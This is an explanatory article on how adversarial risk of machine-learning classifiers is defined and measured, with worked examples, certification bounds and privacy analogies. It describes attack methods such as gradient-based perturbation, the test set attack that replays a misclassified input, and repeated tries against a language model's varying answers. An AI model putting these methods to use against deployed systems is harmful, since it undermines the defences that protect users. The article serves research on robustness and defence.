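# Worst-case, distributional and average-case definitions of adversarial risk

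## What an error rate under attack averages over

Adversarial risk is a machine-learning model's error when someone is trying to make it fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces research on such attacks back to 1988, with demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to use a model's gradients (the slopes of its error with respect to its input) to build inputs that cause errors. One group showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network give the wrong answer.

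Researchers share this rough idea but define it differently. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, found several definitions in use even for the simplest problem, with two classes and ordinary straight-line distance. The definitions differ in what the attacker may do, how they limit the attacker, and which models they cover. A published figure such as "24% error under attack" is always an average, and the same model can look safe or hopeless depending on what the average is taken over.

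### Clean error

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad the answer f(x) is when the true label is y. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is an error rate. Training mostly uses smoother losses, which rise gradually as the model assigns less probability to the true label, so an algorithm can use their slope to improve the model.

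The data distribution D is the set of probabilities with which pairs of inputs and labels turn up in ordinary use. Averaging the loss over it gives the standard risk:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from D and E means the average.

With the 0-1 loss, this is the clean error, the share of unattacked inputs that the model gets wrong. Nobody can write down D for photographs, so researchers estimate the clean error as the share of wrong answers on a test set. The estimate applies to later inputs only if they are drawn independently from the same distribution, and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that way.

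### Changed inputs and the budget

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. If only successful inputs qualified, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Most of the technical literature uses the term more narrowly, for an ordinary input x plus a small change δ (the perturbation).

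*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos et al., 2018) distinguishes three definitions of a mistake on the changed input x′ = x + δ. Under "prediction change", the attacker succeeds when the model's answer on x′ differs from its answer on x. Under "corrupted instance", the answer on x′ must differ from the true label of x. Under "error region", it must differ from the true label of x′.

If a model classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat and a small change makes it answer "dog", the attack succeeds under the prediction-change condition, even though the new answer is correct. If someone alters a handwritten 7 until it really is a 1 and the model answers "1", that is an error under the corrupted-instance condition but not under the error-region condition. All three conditions give the same result when the model's original answer is correct and the change doesn't affect the true label.

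Benchmarks use the corrupted-instance condition because labels for the changed inputs usually do not exist, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) states. Pydi and Jog point out that even the best possible classifier can have positive risk under this condition, because two classes may lie so close together that an allowed change moves an input across the true boundary.

The perturbation budget ε exists largely to keep perturbations from changing an image's true class. Many papers justify it by saying that the change should be invisible to people, but Goodfellow gives a different reason. A researcher who wants to score a model on millions of new images cannot pay people to label them all, so the researcher gives each one the label of the nearest labeled image. The budget should then be as large as possible without allowing the class to change.

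The two most common measures of a change to an input are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 186 attack-resistant models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Many of them classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The 20 models tested against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 averaged 91.79% accuracy on clean images and 76.36% under attack. The 98 models tested against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 averaged 87.49% and 53.44%.

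Those averages do not show that the first group of models is better defended, because an error rate under attack means little without its norm and budget. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, moves each by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps. A change of 8/255 to every number has a length of about 1.74, more than three times as long.

With a budget in place, the most common definition is the one that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write as a worst-case loss:

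E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

An error rate under attack averages over randomly drawn starting inputs, and for each one the attacker finds the worst change within the budget. With the 0-1 loss, this average is the pointwise worst-case risk. Carlini and colleagues also give a version that averages the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on each input. This version needs no budget, but it does not give an error rate.

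### Attacks give a floor, certificates a ceiling

The maximum is the hard part of that formula to estimate. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are enough to estimate an average, but random sampling is a poor way to find a maximum. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

An attack searches for a small change to the input that makes the model's answer wrong. The usual method, projected gradient descent, holds the model fixed and computes which direction of change would raise the loss fastest. It takes a step in that direction, brings the result back within the allowed limit if necessary, and repeats. A wrong answer shows that the input is vulnerable, but a right answer doesn't show that it is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. The error rate under attack is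 therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case risk.

A defender wants an upper bound on the risk, but an attack gives only a lower bound. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call reported robustness scores potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction". By their count, three re-evaluation papers had shown that 18 proposed defenses were weaker than first reported. They also suggest checking whether a defense scores better against an attacker who knows everything about the model than against one who knows less. If it does, the search for attacks has failed somewhere, because the better-informed attacker could always have used the other's method.

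A certificate gives the upper bound. One simple method, interval bound propagation, starts with the box of all inputs within the budget and computes a box for each layer that must contain every output the layer could produce from them. If the true class has the highest score throughout the final box, no allowed change to the input can alter the prediction. The boxes are larger than necessary and grow with every layer, so the method fails to certify many inputs that are safe. Exact verification avoids this overestimate, but it is NP-hard, and its running time can grow exponentially with network size.

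The gap between the floor and the ceiling depends heavily on how the model was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both for two CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They trained one model for certification. The other, its teacher, was trained adversarially, meaning on inputs changed to raise the loss.

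| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | True worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | between 63.31% and 64.16% |
| Adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | at least 58.01% |

The first model's worst-case error is known to within one percentage point, not much more than the sampling error of about half a point from 10,000 test images. The second model's has a lower bound but practically no upper bound, because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The second model is probably more robust, since it classified more images correctly under a strong set of attacks (41.99% against 36.69%), but nobody has proved it.

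Carlini and colleagues stress that a certificate's proof covers only the inputs run through the verifier. Each new input needs its own proof, and a statement about the whole distribution is still an estimate from a sample.

### The choices that separate the definitions

Better attacks and tighter certificates reduce uncertainty about a given error rate under attack, but they don't show whether that rate is the right quantity to measure, which depends on five choices.

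In the standard formula, the starting input is drawn at random, which is why Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calls the metric "not truly worst case". Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five grades by how much freedom they have over this input. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match is stuck with that match, and can crop or re-film it only as far as viewers can still enjoy it. A spammer can write any message that carries the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything that unlocks it. In these last two cases there may be no starting input. Only two of the five grades, the indistinguishable change and the change that preserves content, require the attacker to work from a randomly drawn input.

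The error rate also depends on how the inputs are changed. An attacker looks for the most damaging change available, and how close they get depends on what they know. In a white-box attack they have full knowledge of the model, while in a black-box attack they can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Inputs can also change without an attacker, for example through camera noise or bad weather. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, scores this case by probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct when the change is drawn at random from a specified distribution.

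The attacker's budget can apply to each input separately or to all of them together. With four inputs and a per-input budget of 0.5, the attacker can move each input by up to 0.5. If the budget is pooled, only the average movement has to stay within 0.5, so the attacker can move one input by 2 and leave the other three alone. Pooling therefore lets the attacker concentrate the changes on inputs where the model is weakest. A per-input budget can also vary between inputs without being pooled. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) allows the shape and size of the region around each point to depend on the point.

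The standard formula also records only whether an attack succeeds on each starting input, not how many attempts a real attacker would need or what they could do after succeeding. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Needing that many queries is a serious obstacle for an attacker at a guarded door, but a trivial one for someone who has bought a copy of the software.

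Finally, there may be no attacker. The standard formula assumes that every input is attacked, and clean error assumes that none is. Real systems fall somewhere between, but there are few good figures on the share of inputs that are attacked. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. That is about 2% of the uncertain samples, which does not give the share among all pages. The face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, but the share cannot be calculated without the total number of checks.

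Five positions on the right definition come out of these choices:

- Adversarial risk is the error rate when chance draws each starting input and the attacker then makes the worst change within that input's own budget.
- The attacker also picks the starting input and can send it again and again, so a single mistake that they can find is enough to defeat the model.
- The attacker shifts the whole data distribution, and the risk is the highest average loss over all distributions within a set distance of the original, which in the usual version amounts to a pooled budget.
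- A prediction is robust enough if it survives all but a small share ρ of random changes, where ρ is a tolerance fixed in advance.
- The risk is a weighted average of clean error and error under attack, with a weight π on the second equal to the fraction of inputs that come from an attacker.

### A running example

One small model, a two-class linear classifier, is enough to compare all five. It computes w·x + b, where w has length 1, and answers according to the sign. Let m be the signed distance of an input from the decision boundary, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong one. Over ordinary inputs, m is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Inputs have 3,072 dimensions, like a CIFAR-10 image, and the perturbation budget is an ℓ2 length of 0.5, as on the leaderboard.

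The distances are hypothetical and assume a straight boundary. The shortest change that overturns a correct answer therefore runs directly toward the boundary and has length m, so geometry gives the exact risk, with no gap between what an attack can find and what a certificate can prove. A real network's boundary would be curved, and nobody could simply read off the values of m.

The calculation needs one function. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Φ(0) is one half, and Φ(−1) is about 15.9%. The classifier errs on an unattacked input when m is below zero, and zero lies two standard deviations below the mean of 2:

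clean error = P(m < 0) = Φ((0 − 2)/1) = Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%.

That is about one ordinary input in 44. Neither the budget nor the number of dimensions has entered the calculation yet.

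## The case for the worst case at every input

The running example's clean error of 2.3% includes only inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 can also cause errors on correctly classified inputs close to the decision boundary. The standard definition, E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over all changes δ of size at most ε, includes both kinds of error.

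For the linear classifier, the most damaging change runs straight toward the boundary and lowers m by 0.5. The attack therefore succeeds on the inputs with m below 0.5:

pointwise worst-case risk = P(m < 0.5) = Φ((0.5 − 2)/1) = Φ(−1.5) ≈ 6.7%.

The classifier gets 2.3% of inputs wrong without an attack, and the attacker adds the 4.4% that lie on the correct side of the boundary but within reach of it. The total is 6.7%, or about one input in 15, which is about three times the clean error. A budget of 1 would raise the risk to 15.9%, and a budget of 2 to 50%. The number of dimensions still does not affect the risk, because the attacker uses only one direction.

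Pydi and Jog describe the same calculation geometrically. They take the region where the classifier errs, widen it by ε on every side, and measure the probability of the wider region. They also prove that an attacker who shifts the whole data distribution, but moves no input by more than ε, can cause errors with exactly the same probability.

### What counts as an error

The 6.7% figure uses the corrupted-instance condition, which compares the answer after the change with the true label before it. Under the prediction-change condition, the attacker succeeds on any input within 0.5 of the boundary, on either side, which gives Φ(−1.5) − Φ(−2.5), or about 6.1%. This figure excludes the 0.6% of inputs that are too far on the wrong side for any allowed change to alter the answer. It also includes the 1.7% on which the attack would correct a mistake. The error-region condition needs a true label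 for every changed input, and the running example has no rule for assigning one.

A smaller example does have such a rule. Suppose an alarm should sound whenever the first of three switches is on, but a classifier sounds it only when all three are on. The eight settings are equally likely, and the attacker may flip one switch.

- Prediction change: the attacker succeeds on four settings, namely all-on and the three settings one flip away from it.
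- Corrupted instance: the attacker succeeds on five. The classifier already errs on three of the four settings with the first switch on, and one flip silences the alarm on the fourth. The fifth is the setting with only the first switch off, where one flip sets off an alarm that should have stayed silent.
- Error region: the attacker succeeds on seven, because every setting except off-on-on is at most one flip from a setting that the classifier gets wrong.

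If the alarm really should sound only when all three switches are on, the same classifier is perfect, and the order reverses.

| True rule | Clean error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First switch on | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| All three switches on | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* analyzes the general form of this example, in which both the true rule and the learned one require a list of features to be present. When the learned list is much longer than the true one, the classifier looks robust under the first two conditions and fragile under the error-region condition. The paper recommends using the error region by default, since only that condition guarantees that the model is wrong about the changed input. This is hard to do on image benchmarks, because nobody has labeled the changed images.

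A more technical problem is that the average may not exist. Computing it requires the probability of the set of vulnerable inputs, and probability theory assigns probabilities only to "measurable" sets. Pydi and Jog prove that, for any positive ε, some Borel sets (the usual family of measurable sets) are no longer Borel when widened by ε. Some theoretical papers contain incorrect proofs because they overlooked this. One solution is to use the larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets, which ensures that the risk always exists in Euclidean space. An earlier paper by Pydi and Jog, *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (2019), instead restricts the attacker to measurable strategies, which may include random choices. The problem does not affect benchmark figures, since a digital image can take only finitely many values.

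### Why rarity gives no protection

The security argument for the worst-case definition is that attackers search for inputs that cause failures. A failure rate measures how often such inputs occur by chance, which is the right measure for random faults because they are not aimed at weak spots. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls a machine with random faults "Murphy's computer". Security engineers have the harder job of "programming Satan's computer", a phrase from Ross Anderson and Roger Needham for a machine on which an opponent makes errors happen where and when they do the most damage.

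In the running example, an attacker who knows w does not need trial and error. A step of length 0.5 toward the boundary changes the answer whenever any perturbation within the budget could. With a neural network, the attacker can use the gradient instead of w and quickly find failures that random testing would almost certainly miss.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They also argue that the worst case matters even without an attacker, because a system that someone trying hard cannot break probably won't fail through an unforeseen accident either. A low accident rate doesn't show that a system would withstand a deliberate attack.

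This argument assumes that an attacker can find the bad inputs. If no one could find them in a lifetime of computing, their rarity would be a real protection after all. Cryptographers based their definitions of security on that possibility.

### What cryptographers average over

A security proof in cryptography starts with a model of what a reasonable adversary can do. *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) explains that the proof then rules out every successful adversary within the model, including those that use methods nobody has thought of yet. The usual model covers all algorithms whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. An adversary's "advantage" is its chance of success minus the chance of succeeding by guessing.

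That chance is an average over the defender's secret randomness. An attacker who always tries the key made of 128 zeros first will break the encryption whenever that is the key, so the encryption isn't secure for every key. This doesn't matter, because the defender draws the key at random. The key is all zeros with probability 1 in 2^128, and nothing the attacker does can change that.

Classifiers can use secret randomness too. Carlini and colleagues allow it under Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works and should keep only a small secret, such as a key. The secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input qualifies, but an attacker can recover a fixed random vector added to the network's output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

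Randomness also changes what "vulnerable" means. A randomized classifier may label the same changed input correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next, so *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) replaces the fixed set of adversarial examples with a success probability. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019), the defender relabels the training classes at random after the attacker has committed to a change. The defense relies on the unproven assumption that any one change will fail on a substantial share of the relabelings.

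The standard definition of adversarial risk differs from the cryptographic model in two ways. First, it averages over starting inputs, even though the defender does not draw them in secret and a real attacker may be able to choose them. Critics therefore argue that it isn't truly worst-case. Second, it is stricter than cryptography in that it counts an input as vulnerable if a bad change exists, however long it would take to find.

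Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, prove that adversarial examples can exist even when finding them is computationally infeasible. They start with any classifier that has a low clean error but many vulnerable inputs, and attach a short digital signature to each input. The new classifier checks the signature and refuses to answer if it doesn't match. An attacker can still find a change that would fool the original classifier, but then has to forge a signature for the changed input, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker with unlimited time could succeed by trying every possible signature.

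Each input also carries the key for checking its own signature, encoded so that replacing the key would take more changes than the budget allows. Against feasible attackers, the error stays about as low as the original classifier's clean error, but against unlimited attackers it is about as high as the original classifier's error under attack. A second construction, which must always give an answer, has an error rate of almost zero against feasible attackers and about one half against unlimited ones.

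Photographs don't come with signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. The CIFAR-10 results above don't settle this, because on the images where known attacks fail against the adversarially trained model, bad changes might not exist or might only be hard to find.

### How average-case privacy fails

Privacy researchers have had the same argument about averages and worst cases. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a dataset without exposing anyone in it. An algorithm M satisfies it if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every output ω,

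Pr[M(D) = ω] ≤ e^λ · Pr[M(D′) = ω],

where λ is a small number that sets the strength of the protection. The probability comes only from M's own randomness, as Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, point out, and usually that means random noise in the answers. As in cryptography, the average is over the defender's coin tosses and everything else is worst-case.

Differential privacy guards against an attacker who knows every record but one, which many people find unrealistic. Several researchers have proposed requiring privacy only for typical datasets drawn from some distribution. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, reply that assuming such a distribution is really an assumption about what the attacker knows, even though it looks like one about the data. An analyst who wrongly assumes that measurements follow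 a normal distribution may still get a good enough estimate, but if someone's privacy depends on the assumption, an attacker who learns one extra fact can destroy that privacy, and the leak can't be undone.

Their main example shows that this can happen even when the assumption about the data is exactly right. A dataset has n people, each with d features and one secret label, and every entry is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin. A user chooses weights w₁, …, w_d and asks for

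q = Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ · (feature j of person i) · (label of person i).

The quantity q roughly measures how well a linear formula predicts the labels, which is a natural thing to ask. To hide one person's contribution, the algorithm adds noise in proportion to how much that person can change q. With weights of +1 and −1, that change is proportional to d in the worst case, but only to √d on average over random data. The average-case definition therefore permits far less noise.

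Suppose the user already knows the first person's features and submits them as the weights. Each feature squared is 1, so the first person contributes d times their secret label. The other people contribute random terms that mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about √(nd).

Suppose 100 people have 10,000 features each. The first person contributes +10,000 or −10,000, the other 99 contribute random variation with a standard deviation of about 995, and average-case noise adds a standard deviation of 100. The combined standard deviation is about 1,000, a tenth of the signal, so the sign of the answer reveals the label almost with certainty. If the noise is instead on the worst-case scale, for example normal with a standard deviation of 50,000 (five times the number of features), the same guess is right only about 58% of the time.

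Although the data were random coin tosses, the attacker knew the target's features. The attack does not need perfect knowledge, and Steinke and Ullman mention genetic data, where a relative's record might be enough. In the numerical example, weights that match three-quarters of the target's features would still give a signal of 5,000, five times the standard deviation.

### Harmless answers that do harm together

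Steinke and Ullman's second essay, *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (2020), considers what happens when an attacker combines several answers. Suppose an employer learns from its health insurer that 417 employees have a certain condition. That number alone reveals almost nothing about any one employee. But if the answer was 416 yesterday, before a new employee joined, the employer can infer that the new employee probably has the condition.

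If two algorithms satisfy differential privacy with parameters λ₁ and λ₂, publishing both outputs satisfies it with λ₁ + λ₂. Average-case versions have no such guarantee. Steinke and Ullman construct an algorithm that takes a guess at the whole dataset, one bit per person, and scores it by the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. It returns the entire dataset if the score is above a threshold and nothing otherwise.

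With 10,000 people and a threshold of 0.05, a random guess succeeds less than once in three million tries, so the algorithm is extremely safe on average. A second algorithm publishes each person's bit correctly with probability 55% and flips it otherwise. It satisfies even worst-case differential privacy, with λ of about 0.2. Yet its output scores about 0.1 as a guess, and feeding that output to the first algorithm almost always reveals the full dataset.

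The first algorithm represents any system that works well nearly always but fails completely on rare inputs. A classifier with adversarial examples can be described the same way. The attacker uses an earlier answer to find the rare input, so finding it doesn't depend on luck. Attacks that query a classifier repeatedly work in a similar way. Each answer guides the next query, so after the first few, the queries no longer resemble random draws from any distribution the defender considered.

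The failure affects more than one definition. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (2011) gives a short general argument in which one algorithm publishes a yes-or-no fact that the attacker cannot predict, and another publishes whether that fact agrees with a secret. Each output alone looks like a coin toss, but together they reveal the secret.

Bai and colleagues go further, describing a mechanism that leaks nothing under belief-based definitions when it runs once. It publishes the true dataset next to a decoy. The dataset in which a certain secret is true always comes first, so a reader cannot tell which is real. On a second run the decoy changes and the true dataset stays the same, so a reader can identify it by comparing the two outputs.

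Some researchers still defend the weaker definitions. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* accepts that poor composition may be tolerable for a dataset that its owner publishes only once. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) argues that differential privacy often overestimates what an adversary knows. It splits the entries at random and answers different queries from different parts. This gives composition bounds without assuming that the adversary knows so much, and in some settings it can allow more queries than differential privacy would.

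Against this, Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, prove that relaxing the definition gains less than it seems to. They consider any measure of privacy that meets four conditions:

- Reordering the records or relabeling their possible values does not reduce privacy.
- A private algorithm never reveals nearly the whole dataset.
- The total loss of privacy grows more slowly than the number of algorithms run.
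- More data buys proportionally more privacy.

Any algorithm that is private by such a measure has a differentially private counterpart that performs the same statistical tasks with polynomially more data, typically about n² records instead of n. That can still be a large increase, since an algorithm that needed 1,000 records would then need about a million. Bai and colleagues add that the theorem covers only independent records, and that belief-based definitions almost always fail to meet its symmetry conditions.

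### A worst-case guarantee at an average-case cost

Steinke and Ullman would let accuracy, but not privacy, depend on assumptions about the data. Suppose an analyst wants the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees and assumes that nobody has more than $10 million. If the analyst cuts every larger figure down to $10 million, one person can change the average by at most $100,000, and adding noise on that scale protects everyone. If Jeff Bezos turns out to be in the group, the assumption is wrong and the published average will be far too low, but it won't reveal that he is there.

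This carries over to classifiers only in part. Privacy and accuracy are separate properties of a published statistic, whereas an attack on a classifier targets accuracy. The closest counterpart to privacy is stability, meaning that no allowed change to the input alters the answer. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is stable everywhere but useless. Any other classifier has a boundary between answers, and inputs next to it cannot be stable.

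Allowing the classifier to abstain gets around this. Suppose the classifier in the running example declines to answer whenever an input lies within 0.25 of the boundary on either side. This band is 0.5 wide, so no allowed change can move any possible input from one answer to the other, whatever the data distribution. The distribution affects only how often the classifier abstains, which here is on Φ(−1.75) − Φ(−2.25), or about 2.8%, of ordinary inputs.

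But this guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of correct answers. An attacker can still push inputs into the abstention band, and wrong answers outside it stay wrong. If abstentions count as failures, the attacker now succeeds on Φ(−1.25), or about 10.6%, of inputs, up from 6.7%. If only wrong answers count, the figure falls to Φ(−1.75), or about 4.0%. Abstaining suits a system that can hand difficult cases to a person. A car reading a traffic sign, an example from Garg and colleagues, may not have that option.

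For a classifier that must always answer, the standard definition of adversarial risk applies the worst case only to the change made to the input, because the attacker chooses that change. It averages over starting inputs, which is reasonable as long as they come from nature and the attacker has no influence over them.

### Whether the definition is too conservative

A defender can't check what attackers know, but a classifier that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands every less informed one with the same budget. This is a reason to assume the worst case even though, as critics object, real attackers rarely know the model completely or find the best possible change. *Differential Privacy* (2014) gives the usual version of this argument for privacy. It grants that a typical adversary knows far less, but argues that assuming the worst saves the defender from "losing sleep" over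 exactly what the adversary knows.

Even so, assuming the worst case has drawbacks. Bai and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which one person's infection may have spread to everyone else. To hide that person's illness completely, a published statistic would have to look nearly the same as one computed from no records. Adversarial training also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

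With a large enough budget, a useless classifier can even have a lower worst-case risk than a useful one. Suppose the two classes in the running example are equally common and lie symmetrically on either side of the boundary. At a budget of 2, the worst-case risk reaches 50%, the same as for a classifier that gives every input the same answer. Beyond 2, the classifier that ignores its input has the lower risk.

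Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, links this threshold to training. For two one-dimensional normal distributions with equal spread, the best classifier under attack is essentially unique only when ε is less than half the distance between their means, which here is 2. Below the threshold, minimizing a typical convex training loss under attack also minimizes the error rate under attack. That guarantee fails at or above the threshold, but a budget of 0.5 is well below it.

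The definition may also not be conservative enough. Carlini and colleagues admit that small, norm-bounded changes are a "highly limited" model of real threats, since attackers can often change an input much more. They defend robustness to these changes as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. A model that meets the requirement may still fail against that attacker. Those who think the definition is too harsh have a better case against a particular budget ε than against taking the maximum within it, because a smaller ε can represent a weaker attacker, while an average over random changes represents one who isn't searching for harmful changes at all.

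## The case for a stricter definition: attackers who pick the input and repeat it

At the running example's worst-case risk of 6.7%, about one ordinary input in 15 is vulnerable, and an attacker who can choose the input will pick one of those. Goodfellow calls the standard measure an "expectimax" because it takes an expectation (an average) over starting inputs and a maximum over the changes to each. If an attacker can also choose the starting input, the average understates the risk.

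Replacing the average with a second maximum gives a stricter measure:

max L(f(x), y), over every input x that the attacker could send, with its true label y.

With the 0-1 loss, this is 1 if the model makes any mistake within the attacker's reach and 0 otherwise. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with this standard in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers get the trained model and its code, and may submit any picture that all the human judges agree is plainly one or the other. This rule excludes ambiguous pictures, and with them the mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make. A single confident wrong answer breaks the defense, and the first model to survive 90 days wins. To keep defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules require correct answers on 80% of a private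 set of ordinary pictures.

Every model with a clean error above zero scores 1 on the stricter measure if the attacker can send ordinary inputs. Since these models all get the same score, counting how many tries the attacker needs is a better way to compare how hard they are to attack.

### Two assumptions that an attacker can break

Clean error is a reliable guide only if all inputs come from the same distribution ("identically distributed") and each is unaffected by earlier ones ("independent"). In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow treated these assumptions as two separate weak points.

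Attackers break the "identical" assumption by sending unusual inputs, which need not be altered versions of ordinary ones. Goodfellow looked for a strange setting that would fool a model and photographed an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model tagged the photograph only as "material".

Attackers break the assumption that inputs are independent by using what they learned from earlier queries. Once they find an input that causes a mistake, they can send it repeatedly. Most researchers studying adversarial examples leave this out because they draw each starting input separately. Repetition works even with unaltered inputs, so a model may be vulnerable to it even if no small change to an input can fool the model.

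### The test set attack

The simplest attack of this sort is the test set attack, which Gilmer and colleagues use to check whether a proposed threat makes sense. The attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will misclassify an ordinary input. In Goodfellow's version, the attacker tries ordinary inputs until the model misclassifies one, then sends that input repeatedly.

If the clean error is r, the search takes 1/r tries on average. An attacker with m queries spends about 1/r of them searching and the rest repeating the mistake, so

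error under the test set attack ≈ (m − 1/r)/m.

Goodfellow gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean error of 2% and an attacker who may send 10,000 images, as many as the test set contains. The attacker finds a misclassified image after about 50 tries and repeats it for the other 9,950 queries, so the error rate is about 99.5%. In the running example, the clean error is 2.3%, so the search takes about 44 tries and the error rate over 10,000 queries is about 99.6%, even though the classifier's pointwise worst-case risk is 6.7%.

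The formula is a shortcut that works only when m is much larger than 1/r. When m is smaller than 1/r, it gives a negative error rate, although some attackers would get lucky early. The exact average is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m)/(rm).

The difference affects how accurate a model would have to be. Using the shortcut, Goodfellow calculates that keeping the error rate to 5% over 10,000 queries would require a clean error of roughly 1 in 10,000, and suspects that many tasks have an unavoidable error well above that. By the exact formula, a clean error of 1 in 10,000 would still let the attacker reach an error rate of about 37% on average, and keeping it to 5% would require a clean error of about 1 in 100,000.

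The attack takes no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs. Some had dressed up a dachshund, but others had just pointed the camera at a granola bar or a traffic cone.

### Why adversarial training and randomness are not enough

These formulas depend on the model only through its clean error. Adversarial training usually raises that error, which makes the test set attack easier. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with a clean error of 8.3% without adversarial training and 12.2% with it, a difference that would shorten the average search from 12 tries to 8. Goodfellow makes the same criticism of certified defenses, because proving that small changes cannot alter an answer does not correct answers that are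 already wrong.

Abstaining helps only by lowering the rate of wrong answers. If the running example's classifier abstains within 0.25 of the boundary, as before, it gives wrong answers on about 1.2% of ordinary inputs, and the search takes about 82 tries instead of 44.

A classifier that answers at random, with fixed probabilities for each input, is a somewhat better defense. Since a mistake may not recur, the attacker has to estimate how often each candidate input causes one and decide when to stop looking for a better input. But if a wrong label is more likely than the right one for some input, the right label has a probability below one half, and an attacker who keeps sending that input gets an error rate above 50%. Fixed randomness can then reduce the long-run error from 100% to about 50% at best.

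Suppose the running example's classifier adds fresh normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its score each time. An input that lies one unit on the wrong side of the boundary still gets the wrong answer 84% of the time. About one ordinary input in 740 lies at least that far on the wrong side. The attacker can't predict any single answer because of the noise, but can estimate how often an input gets the wrong answer by repeating it.

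### When one success is enough

The test set attack measures the share of queries that go wrong. Some attackers need only one success, and for them the relevant figure is the chance that at least one try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1%, an attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of at least one success and 459 for a 99% chance. In the running example, where p is the clean error, an even chance takes 31 tries, fewer than the average of 44 because a few very long searches raise the average. The same formula applies to a language model that gives varying answers to one prompt, if the tries are independent.

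Attempts are often not independent. Attackers who learn from each answer do better than the formula predicts, while attackers who keep making tiny changes to a failed input may do worse, because the model is likely to respond to every version in the same way.

### What a failed try costs

Whether an attacker can make 69 or 459 tries depends on what happens after a failure. Goodfellow compares two cases. In one, a guard at a secure building photographs each visitor, and a face-recognition system checks the photograph against a list of people allowed in. An intruder might wear glasses patterned to fool the system. Each failed try risks arrest, and someone who keeps coming back in different glasses is even more likely to be caught.

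The pointwise measure is useful here because it gives roughly the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. If that share is low, few will want to try. This deterrent largely disappears if the attackers can buy the same system and test it at home, or if glasses that fool their own models also fool the real system. Even then, a low share helps a little, because the attackers have to recruit someone who has both a suitable face and the skills for the job.

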